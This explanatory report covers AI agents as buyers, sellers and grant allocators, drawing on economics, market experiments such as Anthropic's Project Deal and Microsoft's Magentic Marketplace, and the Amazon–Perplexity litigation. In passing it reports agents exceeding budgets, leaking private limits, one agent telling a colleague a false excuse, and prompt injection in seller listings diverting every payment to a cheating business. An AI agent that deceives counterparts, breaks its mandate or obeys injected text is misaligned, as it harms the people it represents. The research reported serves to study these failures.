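# AI agents as participants in markets and funding decisions: design, legal rules and risks

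## What are AI agents doing in markets and funding decisions?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can take actions, such as sending offers or making payments. While a chatbot can list cheap flights, an agent can also pick one, fill in the passenger's details and pay. *The Future of Agentic AI*, published by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), makes a similar distinction. The DRCF, through which four British regulators coordinate their work on digital services, describes ordinary generative AI as responding to a query, and an agentic system as assessing a goal, planning the work and carrying it out, with effects on the outside world and on other people or agents. Shoppers and companies now use agents to search, negotiate and buy. Grant applicants use them to write proposals, and some funders use them to score applications.

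An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues on agents in digital markets, describes principals on both sides of a deal: consumers who send out assistants, and businesses or platforms that deploy agents to deal with consumers. An agent's mandate is the authority its principal gives it, which covers what it may do, with how much money, and for how long. For example, "Book one return flight to Lisbon, for under €200, by Friday" specifies all three, while "Find me a nice holiday" leaves nearly everything open.

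### Four roles

An AI agent acting as a trader buys, sells or negotiates. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of two travellers whose assistants try to book the same accommodation for the same dates. One traveller cares most about the beach, the other about public transport. The assistants bargain, and one pays the other to give way. The assistant that gave way can later spend the payment on a request that matters more to its user.

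In funding decisions, an AI agent can act as an applicant, which asks for money, or as an allocator, which decides who gets it or advises those who decide. For example, a small theatre's agent might read a foundation's guidelines, draft the proposal and budget, and submit them before the deadline. The foundation may use its own agent as an allocator, to read all 900 proposals it receives and give the trustees a ranked shortlist.

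An intermediary belongs to a platform or a seller and deals with whoever comes to it. One example is Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which chief executive Andy Jassy said had more than 350 million users over the past year, Retail Dive reports. Amazon is the principal, so a customer who asks which kettle to buy is taking advice from the shop. Many shoppers seem content with that. The marketing-technology company Zeta surveyed 2,000 American adults who use AI for shopping, and 73% said they would choose a brand's own AI shopping service over a general-purpose assistant, according to The Paypers' *Zeta survey on AI holiday shopping*. However, 58% said they would trust a recommendation less if they learned that a brand had paid for it.

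Trade and funding can overlap. Tomašev and colleagues imagine research agents that pay one another for access to scientific tools, simulators and data as they work on a question. They compare this to how science funders evaluate individual proposals, but much faster and in smaller units.

### Transaction costs and the firm

Economists explain the appeal of agents mainly through transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a partner, bargaining, and writing and enforcing an agreement. The idea goes back to Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets can coordinate work through prices. He answered that using a market has costs, so a company hires staff and directs them when that is cheaper than negotiating a new agreement for every task.

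Suppose a publisher needs a translation. A freelancer charges £300, and finding, vetting and contracting one takes £120 of staff time, for a total of £420. An employee could do the job for £380, so the publisher keeps the work in-house. If an AI agent handled the search and the contract for £2, using a freelancer would cost £302, and the publisher would have a reason to do that instead. Shahidi and colleagues expect such shifts on a large scale, because agents could learn prices, negotiate, draft contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost.

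They also note that people want an agent either because it may make a better decision than they would, or because it may make an equally good or slightly worse one with far less effort on their part. The second reason matters when judging agents, since an assistant that overpays by a few pounds can still be worth having if it saves an afternoon. Reducing the effort also leads people to do things they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as arranging a repair that wasn't worth three phone calls or applying for a grant too small to justify a week of writing.

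Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, predict that agents will first catch on where people already hire human agents or rely on big matching platforms, as in house buying, job search and freelance hiring. They list startup funding and college admissions, both allocation problems, among the markets where evaluating the options takes the most effort. The direct evidence they cite comes from hiring. One study found that job seekers had better outcomes when interviewed by an AI than by a human, and another found that algorithmic help with application essays raised hiring rates. Most of the rest of the chapter is forecast, and it leaves the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

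### When the agent's choice is the wrong one

Someone hired to act for another person, the principal, may have different aims and may know things the principal cannot see. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. An estate agent on a 1.5% commission, for example, earns only £150 more by getting the seller another £10,000, so may well prefer a quick sale. Economists usually assume the principal's wishes are known and look for contracts that stop the agent shirking.

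Shahidi and colleagues describe two ways an AI agent can end up with the wrong idea of what its principal wants. The principal may be unable to state their preferences fully, as nobody can rank the whole Netflix catalogue, or the agent may misread the preferences they did state. These errors matter more when the principal cares about more things. A home seller wants a high price and a fast sale, so an agent needs to understand little beyond the trade-off between them. A buyer weighs location, commute, schools, layout, age and resale value, and small errors about each add up. By this reasoning, people should hand over selling to agents sooner than buying.

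A tight mandate limits the damage from a misunderstanding, but each time the agent stops to ask for approval, it uses up some of the time it was meant to save. Shahidi and colleagues therefore treat knowing when to act and when to defer as a separate design problem. The company that supplies the agent may also earn money from steering it, a conflict that a mandate does not remove.

Harm can also fall on people outside the bargain, which economists call an externality. If writing a grant proposal takes almost no effort, each applicant benefits from sending twenty, but the volume burdens the funder and more careful applicants. Shahidi and colleagues list congestion among the new frictions that agents bring to markets, and warn that adopting agents can be rational for every user while leaving the overall result worse than it could have been.

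### Public goods and the rules for dividing money

Public goods benefit many people whether or not they pay, and open-source software is a standard example. Suppose 1,000 companies use a code library, and each would lose £50 a year without it. Maintenance costs £20,000 a year, well below the total benefit of £50,000, but no single company gains enough to pay for it alone, and each can hope that the others will. The market may therefore leave the library without a maintainer. Governments, foundations and shared funds exist partly to pay for goods like this.

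A fund then needs an allocation mechanism, meaning a rule that turns bids, votes, scores or predictions into a division of goods or money. Examples include an auction and a panel that scores proposals and funds them from the top of the list until the money runs out. Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents make it much cheaper to find out what people want, enforce commitments and check identities, so that mechanisms that once worked only in theory become usable.

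Any rule that counts people is open to a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many to gain votes, money or influence. For example, if a £10,000 fund splits its money in proportion to the number of supporters, project A with 60 supporters gets £6,000 and project B with 40 gets £4,000. If B's owner opens 80 false accounts, B appears to have 120 supporters and gets £6,667, while A's share drops to £3,333. Software that can fill in forms and write plausible messages makes false accounts cheaper to run. It may also make identity checks cheaper, and which effect is stronger will depend on the fund and its checks.

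### Spontaneous or intentional, permeable or impermeable

Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another. They classify these economies by origin and permeability. An economy's origin is intentional if someone builds it for a purpose such as safe experimentation, and spontaneous if it emerges as a side effect of many people adopting agents. Its permeability is how much events in the agent market can affect the human economy, and vice versa.

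The two axes, origin and permeability, are independent. A laboratory where agents trade play money is intentional and close to impermeable. The paper describes early proposals for AI sandboxes as intentional but permeable. An agent economy that nobody planned could still end up partly sealed, for instance if humans and AI systems found it awkward to do business with each other. A fully permeable economy of spontaneous origin is, in practice, AI agents taking part in the existing economy.

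They expect that last case by default because permeability results from the choices of many people and firms, and no single actor controls it. If one bank kept agents away from its accounts, its customers could move to a bank that allows agents. Sealing off the agent market, even partly, would therefore take coordination, which is hard to get.

The argument makes a good case for permeability but a weaker one that a vast agent economy is coming. For that, the paper relies on the spread of agents and of common standards that let them connect to tools and to each other. There is also some tension in calling permeability the "controllable design variable" when nobody in particular controls it, though governments might, at least within a sector. The paper considers it likely that riskier sectors will require tests in a sealed environment first, and it discusses special currencies for agents as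 another partial barrier. It opposes a complete seal, since a market with no connection to human needs would be useless, but warns that problems could spread from a permeable agent market. Its example is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices.

### How far adoption has gone

Shopping agents differ a good deal in how much they do without asking the user. *When AI Clicks "Pay"* (Earp-Thomas, 2026), a US law firm's note on payments compliance, describes three levels of autonomy. In assisted shopping, the most common form in February 2026, the AI finds and compares products and may prepare the checkout, but the user approves each payment. At the next level, the user sets conditions in advance and the agent buys once they are met, for example ordering a pair of shoes when the price drops below £60. A fully autonomous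 agent receives only a goal, and chooses and makes the transactions itself.

Observers disagreed early in the year about how far the top level existed in practice. Earp-Thomas described autonomous shopping agents as growing rapidly. The British regulators' paper of March 2026 used its own scale, rising from "assistant" and "operator" to "collaborator" and "autonomous actor". Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* reports that most deployments were then at the lower two levels, while the upper two remained largely theoretical.

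In January 2026 the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, wrote in *AI'll get that!* that personal shopping agents might arrive within five years. By late November Meta had launched its personal agent Muse in the UK, after wide adoption in the US, with Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer, easyJet and others as partners. Muse can help with shopping, fill in forms and book travel, and regulators advise consumers to check which tasks an assistant may carry out without approval, according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta's AI assistant*. The payments company GoCardless says in *Black Friday* that the UK's first agentic account-to-account payment took place in September 2026. The payment was a recurring donation to Trussell, a charity that supports food banks, and one-off payments followed a month later. GoCardless developed the checkout in a Financial Conduct Authority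 testing programme and kept a human in the loop. The trial was intentional and permeable in the terms of *Virtual Agent Economies*, because a regulator oversaw it and it moved real money.

Consumers are much more willing to let AI help with research than to let it buy things for them. In a survey cited in the DRCF's report *Consumer Interest and AI*, 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices and 11% trusted it to place an order, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026). In another survey it mentions, 60% said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. The summary gives no sample sizes or question wording, but a poll by the identity company Signicat found a similar drop. In that poll, 65% of European consumers welcomed AI help with tasks such as finding information and filling in forms, while 19% would trust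 AI with a small purchase and 8% with an expensive one, as IT-Online's *Consumers not ready for AI to make purchases on their behalf* (2026) reports.

Exact percentages are less reliable, because they vary with the question and with who answers it. In a YouGov poll about Black Friday, 5% of shoppers were comfortable with AI completing a purchase after asking for approval and 4% with AI buying unprompted, according to Coupons in the News' *Shoppers Are Skeptical About Letting AI Do Their Spending And Saving*. Among Zeta's respondents, who all already shopped with AI, the figures were 50% and 9% for buying holiday gifts within a budget. The payments company Adyen reported that almost half of UK consumers would trust AI to shop and pay for them, based on a survey of 2,000 adults covered in The Independent's *Almost half of UK consumers would trust AI to shop for them*. A year later, in a YouGov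 survey for GoCardless, 13% of UK adults said they were likely to let AI make a payment in the next twelve months. This gap probably exists partly because people can be open to something without expecting to do it soon. The logistics company Radial found that 58% of its respondents were open to ordering through an AI assistant and 6% had done it, according to CXM's *Consumers Will Let AI Shop for Them, Just Don't Touch the Card* (2026).

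Full delegation may start with groceries. Coupons in the News reports that more than one in five respondents to a survey by the shopping-rewards company Wildfire Systems were happy for AI to buy groceries or household items without asking, though few wanted it to choose clothes or travel. A standing order for detergent requires very little knowledge of the buyer's tastes, which fits the prediction by Shahidi and colleagues that simple preferences are the easiest to delegate.

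The amount of money agents move is harder to establish. The trade publication PYMNTS found that 25.8% of US consumers had used AI to discover products in the year to August 2026, up from 22.9% in the June survey. In its report *From Prompt to Purchase*, those who shopped with AI estimated their AI-assisted spending over three months at $1,039 on average. That sum includes purchases in which the AI only helped with research and the shopper paid in the usual way, so it is a poor measure of agents' own payments. About 60% of shoppers' most recent AI-assisted purchases were made on Amazon, and only 2.5% of buyers gave a direct link from the AI tool as their main reason for buying where they did.

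PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales* reports a study in which none of the merchants could fully connect visits from AI to completed sales. In the same study, 6% of consumers would let an agent buy on its own. Retail Dive cites a projection by the consultancy McKinsey and the retail-property association ICSC that agentic commerce in the United States will reach $1 trillion by 2030. These figures all concern shopping and don't show how many grant applicants or funders use agents.

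## How well do agents buy and sell for the people they represent?

To judge whether an agent got a good deal for the person it represents, researchers need to know what that person wanted, how much they would have paid, and what a different agent would have achieved. Spending totals don't include this information, and shops rarely have all of it, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers invent the preferences or ask people about them beforehand.

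### A market in the office

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had AI agents trade its employees' own belongings for them. In December 2025 it recruited 69 employees in San Francisco and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions. For one week the agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the messaging platform Slack without asking anyone for approval.

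Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Because models were assigned at random, Opus users are unlikely to have done better just by having nicer things to sell. In one of the all-Opus markets, the deals were real and people met to exchange the goods, though participants learned which market it was only after they had filled in a survey. Agents in that market listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One person received a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

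People represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for each of the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are sizeable, since the median price was $12.

Anthropic acknowledges that Opus's advantage may come partly from finding better opportunities, because models were assigned to people at random but the agents chose which deals to pursue. The participants were also volunteers at an AI company trading with colleagues, and one asked Claude to be nice because the other traders were coworkers. Strangers trying to make money may behave very differently.

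### Transfers and gains

In different copies of the market, the same seller sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 through an Opus agent and for $38 through a Haiku agent. In the $65 sale, the seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they met in the middle.

With Opus, the seller is $27 better off and the buyer $27 worse off. Suppose the seller would have taken any price above $30, and the bike was worth $100 to the buyer, the limit the buyer's agent had announced in its first post. The sale then creates $70 of benefit, and the price only affects how the two people split it.

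| Outcome | Seller gains | Buyer gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at $38 | $8 | $62 | $70 |
| Sale at $65 | $35 | $35 | $70 |
| No sale | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Sale at $65 to a keener buyer, who values the bike at $140 | $35 | $75 | $110 |

Economists call the move from $38 to $65 a transfer, because one side gains what the other loses. Their combined gain grows only if agents reach a deal that wouldn't otherwise have happened, or find someone who wants the bike more. If everyone switched to an agent that haggled better, the advantages would largely cancel out, but buyers and sellers could both benefit if everyone's agent got better at finding matches.

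The price effects in Project Deal therefore measure who came out ahead, not whether agents made trade more valuable. The extra deals are better evidence of added value, but an Opus agent may have bought something that a Haiku agent would have bought a little later. An item was about seven percentage points more likely to sell if an Opus agent offered it, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. Of the 782 deals across the four markets, 186 were in the real one, where every agent was Opus, and the other three markets averaged about 199 each, so giving everyone the stronger model did not obviously produce more trade.

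*Who Should Know What?* (2026) draws the same distinction, with Project Deal as an example. It adds that an agent that knows exactly how much a thing is worth to each party can find better trades, but may also demand a larger share of the gain and so prevent a deal. To measure the gain from trade, researchers need a comparison without trade, as in *Diagon* (2026), a testbed where some agents trade tasks and others do all their own.

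Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (September 2026), concentrated on matching. Employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would like. Participants also ranked ten books themselves so that the researchers could check the agents' predictions. Across all possible pairs of those books, the agents correctly predicted which one the participant preferred 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

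Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it is still far from knowing someone's taste. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about the people they represented, and less because they traded badly. Shahidi and colleagues similarly argue that agents struggle most when the person they represent cares about many things at once. Asking a few more questions in the interview might help more than using a better negotiator.

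### When one side has the better agent

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Automated but Risky Game* that the weaker agent tends to get the worse deal. They had nine models bargain over real products, from electronics to cars and houses, with each model playing buyer and seller against every other. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its own budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. They had up to 30 rounds to reach a deal. The team sampled 50 products and tried five budgets for each, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. At the lowest budget, the right decision for both agents was to walk away.

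Zhu and colleagues measured how unequal ability between agents affects the price, using 39 negotiations that ended in a deal with every pairing of models they compared. The baseline was the price when a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, represented both sides. When a weaker model replaced the seller's agent, the seller received 9.5% less on average, and 14% less with GPT-3.5, the weakest model. When a weaker model replaced the buyer's agent instead, the buyer paid about 2% more.

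These percentages are shares of the sale price, so they understate the effect on the seller's profit. If a shop buys a product for $80 and its agent sells it for $90.50 instead of $100, the price is 9.5% lower, but the profit falls from $20 to $10.50, or by nearly half. The average payment in these deals was about $1.4 million, so the result mostly reflects house sales and is weak evidence about products like headphones.

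The weaker models also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, agreed to pay more than its budget in almost 12% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes an agent with $500 to spend on an iPhone that bought one for $900. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers' agents bargained less when they had more to spend, and some revealed their budget despite instructions to keep it private. Sellers' agents then raised their offers towards that figure, sometimes above the retail price. In the office market, the agent looking for a bicycle also told everyone it had up to $100 to spend.

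Nearly all of these models are now old, but the gap between models persists among newer ones. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models each run a simulated online business for a year and bargain with suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of the available bargaining range for itself, and Kimi K2.6 kept 60%. Almost every honest negotiation that the agents finished ended in a deal, so the models differed almost entirely in how good their deals were. The choice of buying model mattered about four times as much as which of six behaviours the supplier followed.

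*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, found that a more capable buyer did not necessarily keep more of the profit, and that capable models tended to split it more evenly. The study repeated the test with three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.2, after tripling the profit at stake, and reached the same conclusion for companies that automate purchasing. An even split gives the supplier more than a buyer seeking the lowest price would want.

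Agents can also negotiate well by human standards and still leave their users at a disadvantage. *PieArena* (2026) compares agents with 167 negotiation sessions between people at an elite business school and concludes that the leading models perform at the level of MBA students. But that may not be enough for a car buyer if the dealer's agent is better.

### Does it help to tell an agent to be tough?

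Some people in Project Deal asked their agent to be friendly, and others told it to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". The aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the difference was only about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive buyers paid no less than anyone else, and aggressive sellers were no more likely to sell. The agents could follow instructions about manner. When one participant asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, the agent wrote pages in that character.

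A much larger experiment found that style does matter. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) summarises a competition in which people from over 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then faced one another in more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents consistently did better than cold ones. An agent named "The Art of the Deal", whose instructions put winning above fairness, struggled because other agents kept walking away. "Therapist 2.0" did well by building rapport first, then using what it learned to get as much as it could. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the competition, treats warmth and dominance as separate qualities, so an agent can have plenty of both.

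These results can be reconciled, because the competitors wrote whole strategies while the office workers mostly added a remark about tone at the end of a short interview. The winning entry told its agent to prepare by working out its goals, how much each issue mattered and when to walk away. With only 69 people, Anthropic would also have struggled to detect a modest effect. It notes that its result is in tension with earlier work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that how people prompt their agents affects performance. In Project Swap, where Anthropic could rerun each trading floor dozens of times, the choice of model again made more difference than the instructions.

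### What agents pick from a list

In most shopping, the shop sets the prices and the agent only has to choose a product. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to test what influences that choice. They showed Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash pages of similar products and randomly shuffled the positions, prices, ratings and badges. The shuffling means that if an agent picks a product more often when it is on the top row, the position caused the difference.

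A product's position on the page strongly affected how often agents chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first raised its chance of selection about as much as halving its price. An "Overall Pick" badge from the platform raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 8% and 9%. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference, but telling it to prioritise price made it more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge.

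Allouah and colleagues also found that replacing one version of a model with another could shift sales between products even when the shop stayed the same. This design isolates causes well, but it includes no shopper with known tastes, so it can show that a choice was wrong only in tests where one product is plainly the best. Newer models did better on those tests, though agents could still miss small advantages in price or rating.

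Stronger models are now less swayed by the order in which options appear. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels, showing each choice in both orders. Five models, all fairly small, picked the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23 responded to what the hotels offered but valued it differently. On the same choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and the small model Phi-4 Mini at $393. Judging by their choices, one extra point on a ten-point review scale was worth $107 to GPT-5.4 and $500 to GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the same family. Either value might suit some travellers, but the models had no traveller to ask about preferences. Switching to a cheaper model can therefore change what a person buys as well as how well the agent buys it.

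Sellers can also influence agents with a few words. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) put two equivalent products side by side, added a sentence to one of them, and raised its price until the agent chose it only half the time. At equal prices, the agent chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time for each of six different sentences, but the price increases needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. At the top of that range, a seller could charge about $121 for $100 headphones and still get half the sales. Most of the seven models tested were older, and GPT-4o was the main reference. A claim such as "chosen by over 10,000 customers" may be useful information if it's true, so the measure combines reasonable persuasion with bias.

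Allouah and colleagues had an AI rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. In three quarters of cases the change made no significant difference, but in some the difference was large, including a gain of nearly 22 percentage points for a mousepad. *Toolflation* (2026) tested newer models as sellers in markets for software tools, and they rewrote their descriptions without being told to. Claude Opus 5 did so on 98% of its turns, Grok 4.6 on every turn and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 77%. A sale won this way is usually one that another seller lost, and if every seller rewrites, the buyer's agent only has more advertising to read.

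*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that much of this literature is limited because researchers write the queries and send them straight to a model, bypassing the consumer products that shoppers use. A shopping app may add its own search, filters and instructions, which could reduce a bias or introduce another.

### Searching, and stopping too soon

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built an open-source simulation for Microsoft in which shoppers' agents had to find sellers before buying from them. Agents for up to 100 customers looked for restaurants or building contractors among up to 300 businesses, each with its own agent. The customers' agents could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. For example, a customer might want a plate of flautas somewhere with outdoor seating and live music, and only the restaurant's agent could confirm that it had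 both.

The researchers gave each customer a score called utility:

utility = value of the order × fit − price paid

Fit is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The value is twice the average price of the order, so if flautas cost $11 on average, they are worth $22 to the customer. Buying them for $11 at a restaurant that meets every requirement gives a utility of $11. If the customer requires live music, paying $9 at a restaurant without it gives a utility of minus $9, because the meal counts as worth nothing. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities. The all-or-nothing rule is convenient, but it makes mistakes look worse than they would be for most diners.

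Asking questions helped the agents. Using an ordinary text search, the agents on leading models produced more welfare than a simple rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes but had no information about seating or music. When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. As in the bicycle example, this is a gain, because a customer who finds the right restaurant is better off and the restaurant loses nothing.

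Welfare fell when the search returned 100 results instead of three, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. They also tended to take the first offer, which they accepted between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business an advantage of 10 to 30 times. Accepting the first offer does no harm if the offers are identical, but if a later one would have been better, the customer loses out and businesses have more reason to answer quickly than to improve what they sell.

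Kireyev's hotel test doesn't settle whether newer models still take the first offer that comes in, because it shows them all the options at once. An agent may judge a complete list fairly and still not wait for more when offers arrive one at a time.

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat. These businesses' descriptions included invented awards, fake reviews and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants, as well as prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads to make the agent act against its principal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics, and GPT-4.1 was almost as robust. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, prompt injection often sent every payment to the cheating business. All the markets were static, so neither customers nor their agents could learn which businesses had deceived them.

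### Happy customers with worse deals

The optimistic reading of these experiments is that agents lower transaction costs, as Shahidi and colleagues predict, and that people are happy with the result. The office market partly supports this. Most volunteers said they would take part again, and 46% would pay for such a service. Anthropic also asked for ratings of how fair individual deals were, from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was about 4.

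But people with the weaker agent rated their deals about as fair, with an average of 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents and 4.05 for deals by Opus agents. Anthropic worries that if some people have much better agents than others, those who lose out may not realise it, which could let inequality grow unnoticed. These participants saw the results of all four markets side by side before giving their ratings, so people in an ordinary market would have even less information to judge by.

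The ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because the scale has unfairness at both ends, so deals that favour the buyer and deals that favour the seller can average out to 4. Anthropic also asked people to rank the four markets by everything they had bought and sold in them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. At least 20 would have had to prefer their Opus result to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the test could have missed a moderate preference for Opus. The 11 were not necessarily mistaken, since someone may reasonably prefer paying $3 too much for the lamp they wanted to getting a bargain on something else.

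Every agent in Project Deal worked for the person it represented, but a shop's own assistant may not work for the shopper. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi and colleagues tested how much that could matter by having 2,012 people choose an e-book with either an AI assistant or a conventional search page. According to the summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), an assistant that actively promoted randomly chosen "sponsored" books got many more people to pick one than prominent placement in the search results did. When offered $1 in place of the book, however, they were not significantly less willing to keep it. They may have been happy with the books, or the $1 offer may be too crude a test to detect a slightly worse choice.

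Asking users also misses what their agents told other people. One agent in Project Deal, arranging for a colleague to spend a day with its user's dog, falsely explained a delay by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. That did no harm, but a false statement about who owns a car or whether its brakes work could do a lot of harm. *BazaarBench* (2026), a test of agents in person-to-person markets, compares what agents claim and do with records of who owns each item, what condition it is in and what the seller has already promised. It can count a sale as a failure even if the sale goes through on the platform, for instance because the agent had promised the same bicycle to someone else.

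## How could a market be designed for agents?

A marketplace can prevent some bad deals without improving anyone's agent. If agents keep promising the same bicycle to two buyers, the platform can lock a listing after the first promise, or hold a deposit that the seller loses if the promise is broken. Economists call choosing such rules market design. Many existing rules work only because people find it tiresome to write a hundred messages or open a hundred accounts, and agents remove that limit. Agents may also make it practical to use some rules that were too demanding for people.

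### Whose agent may enter

A marketplace has to decide which agents can use it. Shahidi and colleagues compare the options to bowling, where players either bring their own shoes or rent the alley's. A bring-your-own agent works for the shopper on many sites and can compare prices between them. A "bowling-shoe" agent belongs to the platform, needs no setup and can use data that the platform keeps from outsiders. However, it may steer the shopper towards whatever suits the platform, and it might ignore what other shops sell.

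A platform that lets in outside agents avoids the cost of running its own, but it loses information about its customers and the chance to influence them. Shahidi and colleagues warn that platforms might therefore block outside agents, and Amazon has tried to do so in court.

The case concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. In an October letter, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome, identify its agents, and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Amazon sued in November. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted shoppers to keep seeing its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon while the case continued,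 but an appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled the order. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US hacking law that lets a company sue someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, obtains information from it and causes at least $5,000 of loss in a year. The appeal depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers.

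*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Perplexity's Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser does. Its assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the person using it is the one accessing Amazon.

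The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Civil liberties groups had opposed that reading too (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*). But the judges limited their decision to the meaning of "access" in the hacking laws and to the facts before them. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds and noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service.

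The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now pursue the shoppers instead. He also points out that a company that does more of the work for its users might at some point count as the one accessing the site, though no court has yet defined that point. He worries that people may face serious liability by not reading a website's terms if those terms can make any visit unlawful, but that a shop that has clearly refused agents has little protection if the terms have no force.

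The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's next attempt to block Perplexity on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had trimmed the amended suit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling depended on where Comet's software ran, so a version that works differently could lead to a different result.

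Amazon has also blocked Muse, Meta's agent, this time relying on its Conditions of Use. Constantin reports that, according to Amazon, Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's shopping pages. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. An Amazon spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

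Better technology could answer the first two complaints, since an agent can announce itself and prove its authority without handling a password. The third would remain, because an agent that chooses by its user's criteria has to bypass the shop's.

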